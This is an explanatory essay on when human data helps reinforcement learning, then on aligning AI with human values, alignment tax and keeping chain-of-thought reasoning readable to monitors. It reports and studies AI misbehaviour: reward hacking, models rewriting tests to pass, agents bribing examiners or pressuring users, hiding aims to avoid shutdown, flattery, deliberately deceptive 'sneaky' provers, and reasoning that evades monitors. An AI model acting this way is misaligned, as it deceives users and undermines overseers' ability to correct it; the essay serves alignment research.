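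The two versions of Diplodocus used different values of λ in training. Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much too large to be due to chance. Human data clearly improved the final result against human opponents. The two runs of DORA had reached different equilibria, so there is little reason to think longer self-play would have closed the gap.

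### Cooking with a partner

Unlike Diplomacy players, who are both rivals and allies, players of the video game Overcooked share a single score. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate. In one kitchen, the best plan may be for the person to fetch an onion while the agent serves the finished soup. But a person standing beside the plates will probably decide to serve it. If the agent expects the person to follow the best plan, it also goes for a plate, and nobody fetches the onion.

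The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in two. They trained one network to imitate the players in the first half and used it as a training partner for an RL agent. A second network imitated the players in the other half and served as a test partner. Self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the first network did much better. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly, probably because a network trained on so few games predicted their actions poorly. As in Diplodocus, the human data was used to model the agent's partner rather than to give the agent actions to copy.

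Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found another way to train good partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train many self-play agents separately and save copies of each at several points in training.
2. Train a new agent to cooperate with all of the saved copies.

The separate agents have different conventions, and the early copies are clumsy, so the new agent has to adapt to partners with a range of habits and skills. When paired with real people, it scored significantly higher than self-play agents and agents trained with an imitation of a person, and people strongly preferred it. An agent for this game doesn't need recordings of people if its training partners vary enough. In the road example, an agent trained with both populations could see which side an approaching car used and choose the same one, but only if it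 had time to adjust.

Training with varied self-play partners can still leave an agent unprepared for some human preferences, because the partners use different strategies but all pursue the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. All the self-play agents learn to make onion soup, so an agent trained with them never works with a partner that prefers tomato soup, and it spoils the soup when a person wants tomato.

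*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) extends this approach and reports better coordination from combining varied partners with varied environments. In its tests, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent, including one trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

### Other-Play and Hanabi

Other-Play tries to avoid arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduces it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 when paired with its copy. If its partner was trained independently and also settled on one of the nine, they have a 1/9 chance of matching, so the agent earns 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it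 is the only one that stands out.

The method uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave it unchanged. If φ is one of these relabellings and J is the score of a pair of players, Other-Play looks for the policy π with the highest average value of

J(π, φ(π))

over all φ. The agent has to cooperate with a partner that follows the same policy but may have different labels for things. A convention such as "always pull lever three" then fails, because the partner's lever three is usually a different lever.

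Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colour or rank to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Agents trained by self-play invent private codes that a human partner would have no way of knowing. For instance, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes using the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. The five colours can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways without changing the game. Other-Play relabels them at random during training, so agents can't rely on a code that depends on blue but can still use hints whose meaning doesn't depend on a particular colour.

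*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Other-Play improved results with both independently trained agents and people. But Other-Play requires the symmetries in advance, and finding them can be computationally hard. Cui and colleagues instead train a series of agents, each learning to cooperate with the one below it, and get competitive results without a list of symmetries.

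Other-Play cannot solve the road example. Swapping left and right leaves the unmarked road unchanged, and neither side stands out as the 0.9 lever does, so no policy matches its relabelled partner more than half the time. When several conventions are equally good, information about which one people use has to come from outside the game.

### Driving with and without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. Its system, GIGAFLOW, learned to drive from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated self-play, without any recordings of people. A single policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including systems built specifically for each one. In simulated traffic consisting only of copies of itself set to drive safely, it travelled more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

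However, the developers had supplied the main conventions in other ways. One of the reward's nine terms favours staying in the lane and driving in its designated direction, and others penalise crossing a stop line at a red light, reversing, and uncomfortable acceleration. The policy doesn't have to work out which side of the road to drive on, because the map and the reward already specify it. The developers also varied the weights of the reward terms between simulated drivers, so the policy learned among cautious, aggressive and occasionally reckless drivers, similar to the varied partners in Overcooked.

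The benchmarks are also a limited test of coordination, because simple formulas or rules controlled the other vehicles, even where they followed the recorded paths of human drivers. Good results there don't show how the policy would interact with a human driver at a junction.

By contrast, in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) rewarded their agents only for reaching a destination and penalized them for deviating from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. The table shows collision rates in 10,000 new scenes, first when the policy controlled every vehicle and then when it controlled one vehicle among replayed human drivers.

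| Training | With copies of itself | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Imitation alone | 14.1% | 14.4% |

Self-play agents collided three times as often among human drivers as among copies of themselves. They had learned to drive close to other cars, which is reasonable if every other driver reacts as they do. The penalty cut collisions among human drivers almost in half, and among copies the agents still reached their destinations about as often as before. Agents trained by imitation alone had a similar collision rate among human drivers, but they reached the destination in only 44% of those trials, compared with 76% for self-play with the penalty.

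In a larger experiment, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on about 63 years of simulated driving. Agents trained with self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes with replayed human drivers. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7%, and 30 hours did no better, at 0.8%. An imitation system that used 52 days of human driving had a rate of 1.6%. The small amount of data needed suggests that the agents learned to drive from self-play and used the human data mainly to learn a driving style that others could anticipate.

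With the human data, the car left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, so the share of trips completed without a collision or road departure stayed at about 97%. But the remaining crashes were much less severe. Among those the car caused, the share in which its speed changed by more than 15 miles an hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

All these tests use recordings, and a recorded driver cannot brake or swerve in response to the agent. Some collisions are therefore unavoidable, and an agent gets no credit for communicating its intentions well.

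### Giving way at a junction

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) examines which traffic rules self-play produces. The researchers trained agents in the style of GIGAFLOW on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road meets one on a side road, where a line marks that drivers must give way. No cars collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the line changed the behaviour in only one scene.

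The agents reliably avoided each other, but not by following traffic law. A person on the main road would expect to go first and might not brake for a car that pulled out. These agents had about a tenth as many weights as GIGAFLOW's and did much worse on the benchmarks, so some of their faults may disappear with more training. They would probably still ignore the line, because the reward gives agents driving among copies of themselves no reason to obey it.

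Sisask and colleagues suggest adding reward terms or human data. They have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way properly, so it is difficult to write a reward for it. Recordings of human drivers are useful because they contain many examples of giving way, a convention that people follow easily but struggle to define.

Other developers want to avoid human recordings. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that such penalties tie a policy to recorded behaviour and limit its exploration. This concern is reasonable for skills such as steering around an obstacle, where a machine may find a better way. It is less persuasive for deciding who goes first at a junction, since even a better rule will cause accidents if nobody else follows it. *SHRED* (2026) also does without demonstrations, but its separate hand-written rewards for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists still contain human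 knowledge about how each should behave.

### Hint or part of the goal

Enough self-play eventually replaced human data in Go, but it never does in the road example. Keeping right earns 1 in one population and −1 in the other, so its value is undefined until we know who else is on the road. Information about human conventions is therefore part of the definition of success, rather than only a hint about how to achieve it. DORA was very good at Diplomacy among copies of itself, which is a different task from Diplomacy among people.

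The same recordings also show how people carry out the task, but they are an imperfect guide to doing it well. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the human drivers' estimated controls in their simulator, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time. Their agents learned to ignore many of these errors and left the road 2% to 4% of the time on the training scenes. A system can use human data to predict its partners and still look for better actions of its own, as Diplodocus did.

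Recordings of people are only one source of information about their conventions. Developers can write a convention into the reward, as they did for GIGAFLOW, or train an agent to work out its partner's habits during a game, as Strouse and colleagues did. An agent that could practise safely with people would learn their conventions from experience, but the information would still come from people.

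## What follows for giving AI systems human values

People want AI systems to drive on the correct side of the road, but also to be honest, respect people's wishes and avoid harming them. AlphaGo Zero's success can seem to count against teaching systems these values. The argument is that if human knowledge held back a Go program, human values will hold back more general systems, so developers should leave values out or let the systems discover their own.

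The premise is less well supported than it sounds, because DeepMind never ran an experiment that changed only the use of human games. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow.

### Means and ends

AlphaGo Zero learned without human advice about how to win, such as which openings are sound. But people still supplied its goal, because the rules and scoring of Go defined winning exactly and completely before training began.

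Suppose DeepMind had reversed the sign of the result z by mistake, so that a loss earned +1. The same network and search would have produced a program that was extremely good at losing, and nothing in its 29 million games would have revealed the mistake. A system can replace human advice about how to reach a goal with its own experience, because the reward measures which methods work better, but it has no such measure for checking the reward itself.

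Values are also much harder to state than the goal of Go, where only the result of the game matters. A person who asks for help with a difficult letter may want it to be honest, kind and persuasive, but there is no formula for trading one off against another, and different people would choose differently. According to 虎嗅网's profile *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the central difficulty is who gets to choose the values. He thinks reasonable people will go on disagreeing, so no one should impose a single moral system on everyone. He also points out that current training methods suit moral theories that add up benefits, and fit poorly with theories based on rights or virtues.

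### R1's preference rewards

DeepSeek's R1 had both kinds of task. For mathematics and code, a program could check the answers. For tasks such as writing, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that there was no reliable reward, so the company relied on human annotation to create examples for supervised training and used RL for only a few hundred steps. The rewards for general tasks came from two learned models:

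- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also made sure that the winning answers were about as long as the losing ones overall, so that the reward model would not simply favour length.
- The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

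The helpfulness reward therefore came from a network trained to reproduce another network's estimates of what people like. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, because it found that more training on them could lead to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is calculated.

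More training makes this worse. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the reward model's top score. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 4 answers, there is a 0.4% chance that a flawed one is among them. If it picks from 1,000, the chance is 63%. RL adds to the problem because once the model has found such an answer, training makes similar ones more common. AlphaGo Zero could train against its reward for 40 days without this problem because the rules of Go determine who won.

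The 400 steps did bring large gains on tests of what users prefer. Over the whole stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, while its mathematics scores rose only slightly. But a version of GPT-4 scores the answers on ArenaHard, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to create its preference pairs. Some of the gain may come from R1 learning to write answers that language models rate highly.

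### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton want to avoid this problem by rewarding consequences. Instead of asking an expert to judge a cake recipe, for example, a system would ask the person who ate the cake whether it was tasty. They accept that a single signal of this kind would not produce an assistant that people could direct as they liked, so they propose a reward that depends on the user's goal. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and put out a number. If the user asked to get fitter, a simple version might be

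r = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps walked

If the user asked to learn Spanish, the reward might be an exam result. The agent would train on r continually, and occasional feedback from the user, such as how satisfied they were, would adjust the weights w. A small amount of human data could thus guide a large amount of learning from experience.

So even these leading critics of human data do not conclude that AI systems should find their own values. They propose that a system learn from experience how to achieve a goal set by the user.

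Silver and Sutton apply their idea of a changeable reward to a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. In their version, people would show concern long before that point, and the reward would change in response. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they see bad results, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in.

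Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning RL agents, agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably learn mainly by RL. In a reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposal would fail for several reasons.

1. An agent can raise each measurement without doing what the user wanted. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker or bribe the Spanish examiner. If the user's satisfaction counts, it could pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.
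2. Adjusting the weights only selects one reward from a family of possible rewards. If every member of the family has this fault, the selection does not help. Byrnes calls such a family a "100-dimensional snake pit".
3. Developers can now correct a bad reward by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. A system that plans well enough would expect this and might hide its aims until nobody could stop it.
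4. Even a correct reward may not produce the intended aim, because an agent plans using its learned estimates of reward, which can be wrong in new situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would trigger the brain's reward, but what they have learned to value leads them to avoid it.

Byrnes also argues that language models pick up much of people's ordinary decency from human text, because they learn to predict what people write and then write the same way. An RL agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream. It has no reason to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream, and no reason to care whether the man gets any. If he is right, removing human text would remove any limit it places on models' ability, but also the source of today's models' good behaviour.

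The first two objections are strong. R1's preference reward had begun to go wrong within a modest amount of training, and R1 had no way to put pressure on its judges. But Byrnes's claim that such an agent's kindness would almost certainly be an act goes much further. He is predicting how systems that nobody has built would behave, and he assumes that nearly all of their behaviour would come from RL. He also thinks that a solution probably exists, because some very capable people are kind.

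### Answers to Byrnes

Silver said in a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes, that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an April 2026 Wired article, he added that his company would develop agents inside simulations, where people could see how an agent behaves towards others. That would help developers catch mistakes, but they would still have to decide what to reward. It also matters who the others are, because an agent can do well with copies of itself and badly with people, as the Diplomacy agent DORA did.

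An Alignment Forum commenter on the post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems, which would give them tools for alignment too. Byrnes replied that companies will probably fix visible cheating with their usual methods, but that this is weak evidence about systems in which RL plays a much larger part. Commercial pressure also protects less when the cheating pleases the customer. Gabriel gives the example of a system trained to win approval, which will find that flattery is an efficient way to get it.

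Another participant made the best case for letting systems discover values. If there are objective moral truths, an AI system's starting instincts may matter less than its ability to find those truths and be moved by them. This argument assumes that such truths exist and that a system that found them would act on them, and AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence for either assumption.

### Writing the rules down

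If values have to come from people, developers can write them as rules, train the system on people's preferences, or train it to imitate people. Earlier results have different implications for each method.

Hand-written rules can leave out something important, as the reward for the circling bicycle did, and some values, such as giving way properly at a junction, are hard to write down. But later training cannot remove a fixed rule, which is dangerous if the rule is mistaken advice about how to play and useful if it is a limit that people really want.

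One way to make written rewards safer is to treat them as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward does not mention lava because she has not thought of it, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

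Their robot asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write what she wrote, given the map she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w\* the weights she really intended, and φ̃ the features of the robot's typical route on the training map when it follows w̃, such as how much grass it crosses. They assume that

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(k · w\*·φ̃)

so Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on that map by her true standards. A larger k means that the robot has more confidence in her care. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w\*. The training map had no lava, so rewards that differ only in their weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and Alice's choice says nothing about which of them she meant.

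Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 as the true reward for crossing a lava square. The target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. A route through one lava square takes 5 steps, and the route around the lava takes 9.

| True reward for lava | Through the lava | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 25 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

Even an uncertain robot would cross the lava, because that route has the better average outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here means going around the lava.

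In their tests, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. The robot that reasoned about Alice's intentions entered lava less often than one that took her reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The task was much harder for both robots when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

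Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge limitations of the method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. It can only consider rewards that its designers enabled it to represent, and the experiments assumed simple, unbiased mistakes. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Byrnes's objection about families of rewards applies here too, because reasoning about Alice's intentions cannot help if every reward the robot can represent leaves out something that matters.

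### Learned preferences and imitation

A reward learned from people's judgements is likely to contain errors. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy protects a system when the reward is wrong but limits its performance when the reward is accurate. A developer who relies on learned preferences therefore has more reason to keep a system close to human behaviour than one who has a proof checker. DeepSeek's decision to stop after 400 steps offers similar protection.

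Imitation can teach values that are hard to define, much as a little recorded human driving made self-taught driving systems safer around people. But it also copies people's faults, and faults in values are harder to remove afterwards. RL could repair the damage done by wrong arithmetic in Misra and colleagues' examples because it used the correct answers. If the examples instead taught a model to be unfair to some group of people, and the people judging its answers shared that prejudice, RL would reward unfair answers.

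Too much imitation of good behaviour can leave a model less able to learn from later training, so more examples are not always better.

### The cost of alignment training

Researchers call the loss of ability caused by training a model to behave well an alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a similar definition for models trained to reason, and counts only a fall in reasoning score. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

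Safety training reduces performance in some experiments, but the size of the loss depends on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which safety training disrupted models' reasoning. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and performance, and a method that leaves the weights most important for reasoning unchanged. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

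*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a promising alternative, which is to add synthetic text to a model's original training data to improve the tendencies the model starts with. The added text improved alignment, worked well alongside later safety training, and had only a marginal effect on general ability.

R1's scores do not suggest that training for human values greatly lowers performance either. In the stage that added the helpfulness and safety rewards, R1 improved on 17 of the 20 tests that DeepSeek reported and got worse on three. But the same stage included more RL on reasoning problems, which could have hidden a small loss.

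### Whether long RL wears human tendencies away

If a model's decency comes from human text, a long period of RL on other goals might weaken it. Byrnes thinks this has begun, and points to signs of callous behaviour in models whose reasoning was trained with RL. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion weights. It concludes that later training and distillation (training one model on another's answers) may systematically weaken safety, and that developers should make safety an explicit aim at those stages.

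Yet the three safest models in that comparison were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to make it unsafe, at least when its developers also train it for safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax* cites a study in which supervised training to imitate worked reasoning, without RL, also severely reduced a model's safety. The cause may therefore be long training that ignores safety, whatever the training method.

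Diplomacy provides the clearest evidence that RL can erase something learned from people, because starting from human play helped an agent little once it trained freely against itself. But the agent lost the conventions of a game, and honesty may be easier or harder to erase. None of these studies tests this, but researchers could train one language model on mathematics for a long time, with and without a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, and measure its honesty and concern for users at regular intervals.

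Safety training may be easy to undo. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that such training often changes whether a model refuses a request more than it changes the model's broader knowledge and reasoning. Researchers have traced refusals to small parts of some networks. If the hypothesis is right, it would help explain why the tax is often small, but further training could also remove the refusals without much effect on anything else. The survey cautions that the evidence covers only selected models and does not show that safety as a whole can be separated from the rest of a model.

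### When a lower score is the right result

A tax measured in test scores can mix real damage with exactly what people wanted. Let R(x) be the task score for behaviour x, and let A be the set of behaviours that people allow. Then

max over x in A of R(x) ≤ max over all x of R(x)

A limit can therefore never raise the best possible score on the task, and it lowers that score whenever people forbid the highest-scoring behaviour. In Go, a prior that excluded the best move was a mistake, but a rule against bribing the examiner is good even though it excludes the most reliable way to get a high mark in Spanish.

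Byrnes mentions programs that pass their tests because the AI system has rewritten the tests to accept anything. A model might solve 70 of 100 programming tasks honestly and pass another 15 this way, for a score of 85. If it never cheats after alignment training but solves only 68 tasks, its score drops by 17 points. Fifteen of those points came from cheating, which the training was meant to stop, and only the other two reflect a loss of ability.

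In real results, an intended drop in score is harder to tell apart from a failure of training. R1 got worse on three tests, including C-SimpleQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese, where its score fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. Part of that fall would be intended if R1 had started to decline questions it should decline, but if it had declined harmless questions or forgotten answers, the training would have a fault that DeepSeek should fix.

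Developers can more clearly measure how much human values lower a model's performance on tasks where those values rule out no useful answers. Honesty and harmlessness don't require a model to be worse at geometry, so a lower score there is a real loss. On tasks where the values do restrict the answers, somebody has to look at the answers that lost points and decide whether people would have wanted them.

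## The cost of keeping AI reasoning understandable to people

People often need to see how a system reached an answer to judge whether the answer deserved to lose points. A language model's chain of thought can show them, if they can follow it. But keeping it readable restricts the model, because people may not understand the reasoning that works best for a machine. DeepSeek measured how much one simple restriction of this kind lowered performance.

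### A reward for staying in one language

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward to discourage this, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution with 80% of its words in the target language earns 1.8 in total, and one entirely in that language earns 2. A wrong solution earns at most 1, so correctness still matters much more than language.

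The language reward can have a stronger effect on problems the model cannot solve. Because GRPO scales rewards within each group of answers, a small difference in reward can affect training as much as a large one. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, but eight are entirely in the target language and the other eight are 98% in it, the first eight get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, the same as if eight answers had been right and eight wrong. The model then learns only about language from a question from which it would otherwise have learned nothing.

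DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a model with 7 billion weights. Without the reward, the chain of thought increasingly mixed languages as RL went on, which made it less readable. Adding the reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. This was a direct comparison, though on only one small model.

### When mixing languages helps

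*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss in QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model. The model switched languages in 77.4% of its solutions to mathematics problems posed in Chinese, but only 0.6% of those posed in English. Blocking English words in its answers to the Chinese problems lowered its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, by 5.6 percentage points.

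Some language switches are clearly useful. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token, while the two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Li and colleagues also examined a small model at several points during RL and found that it mixed languages more as training continued. Its mixed-language answers did better than the others in the same group, so GRPO reinforced them.

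But on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination, blocking English raised accuracy. The model was better at these problems in Chinese but still switched to English. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking words may itself do some harm, whichever language the model has to use. In their tests, R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek had described. They suggest this happened because they always took the model's most probable next token.

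*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese characters notably improved accuracy. Evidently, models don't always reason in the language that gives them the best results. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that reasoning only in Korean clearly lowered accuracy, though less so on questions about Korean culture. Reasoning in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean usually worked better than using either language alone.

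How much performance a model loses when it must reason in a single language therefore depends mostly on the language. English speakers may be able to have a model reason in their own language with almost no loss, while Korean speakers may have to accept a weaker model.

### Solutions that people can check

Reasoning in perfect English can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but people working under a time limit found its solutions harder to judge than those it had written before this training.

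The researchers then tried to train for checkable solutions with a game between two models:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
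3. The verifier trains again on solutions from every round so far, and the process repeats.

The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions to reject arguments that could equally support a wrong answer, so the helpful prover can't rely on persuasiveness alone. Although the training used a small model as the verifier and involved no people, over the rounds people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The training therefore made the helpful solutions clearer to people, but it also produced a model that was better at deceiving them.

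The prover trained to write solutions that are both correct and legible solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) almost eliminated the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to write solutions that can be checked. They used two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solutions in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the solver's final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone scored 57.0% and the solver with the translator scored 56.9%, a difference of one problem. A single model that Kim and Lee trained to do both jobs, using much the same method as Kirchner and colleagues, scored 22.3%.

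The study did not test the translations on people, and the translator was judged faithful only by whether it reached the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Nothing required it to use the solver's method. A translation can therefore help a person check that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it. That may be enough for arithmetic, but it would not help someone who wanted to know whether a model had solved a programming task honestly or had looked for a way to fool the tests.

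### Drift in free training

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) covers 14 finished reasoning models and finds that RL often made their reasoning hard for people and other models to read, even when the final answers were clear. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception. Reasoning was less readable on harder questions.

Jose's evidence on whether the unreadable parts are useful is mixed. When a model had to continue from only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped it reach correct answers. But removing parts of any argument leaves gaps, which could also lower accuracy. When Jose sampled several chains of thought for the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to lead to the right answer. If unreadable reasoning were simply more efficient, one would expect those chains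 to be right more often.

OpenAI's o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a forum discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant doubted that this was a more efficient language than English, since an efficient language would hardly repeat a word for no reason. The participant compared it to the drift of a dialect, because nothing in training rewarded o3 for continuing to write like a person. If so, keeping reasoning readable might lower performance very little, because the odd words would not be contributing anything to it.

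Reasoning can also become hard to follow when it leaves out steps. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how well they could finish the task, using 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models. Reasoning from the highest-scoring models and from the most concise ones helped the weaker models least. Skill itself may make reasoning harder to follow, as when a strong mathematician skips steps that a student would need, but the 12 models differ in many other ways, so the study doesn't prove this.

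Eventually a model may stop writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why current models can't do this on long problems. As a transformer produces each token, information moves only upward through a fixed number of layers. To send a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down and read it again. If a task takes 60 sequential steps and a model can do ten before it has to write, it must write at least five intermediate results. A model that can do 30 steps needs to write only one, and a model that can do all 60 needs to write none.

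OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as base models get better at predicting text (lower perplexity). Some changes in network design also improve such reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gives the example of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so fit more steps between written tokens. OpenAI expects chains of thought to reveal less as models become more intelligent.

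Better prediction of human text, not RL, reduces the need to write reasoning down, although RL is usually blamed. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that two large RL runs did not noticeably reduce how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning. That is compatible with Jose's results, because a monitor may still find the relevant information in text that reads badly.

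Some of the loss looks reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage made the reasoning more useful to monitors in three models whose reasoning other training had obscured. But a private code could in principle be as informative as English, so the reward alone does not guarantee that people can read the reasoning.

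### Predictions made from human concepts

Developers can also build the restriction into a network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

In bird identification, x is a photograph, c might include the wing colour and bill shape, and y is the species. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it, and the model will recalculate the species.

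*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared bottleneck models with ordinary networks on two tasks. In the first, which used 112 concepts for 200 species of bird, the best bottleneck model identified 80.1% of the birds and the ordinary network 82.5%. In the second, the networks graded the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. The bottleneck model, which used ten clinical concepts, did slightly better, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. When the researchers corrected two of the ten concepts, its error fell to about 0.3.

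The difference between the tasks makes sense because doctors grade arthritis largely by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, so the concepts contain most of what the network needs. But bird species also differ in ways that the 112 concepts don't cover. If two species share every listed concept, the network cannot learn to tell them apart.

People have to label the concepts in the training pictures, which is expensive. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) avoided this by having a language model suggest the concepts and a second model score how well each one fits a picture. That made the method practical for ImageNet, where it reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network of the same design.

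These accuracies can make the method look better than it is. A concept score is usually a number such as 0.73, not a yes or no, and a network can use the exact value to carry information unrelated to the named concept. Researchers call this leakage. It raises accuracy, but a person who reads "red wing: 0.73" will misunderstand what the network is using. Forcing the scores to be 0 or 1 removes most of the leakage and usually lowers accuracy.

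### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

The alternative is to let a system learn freely and then study what it has learned. AlphaZero is a good example because it learned chess without human games.

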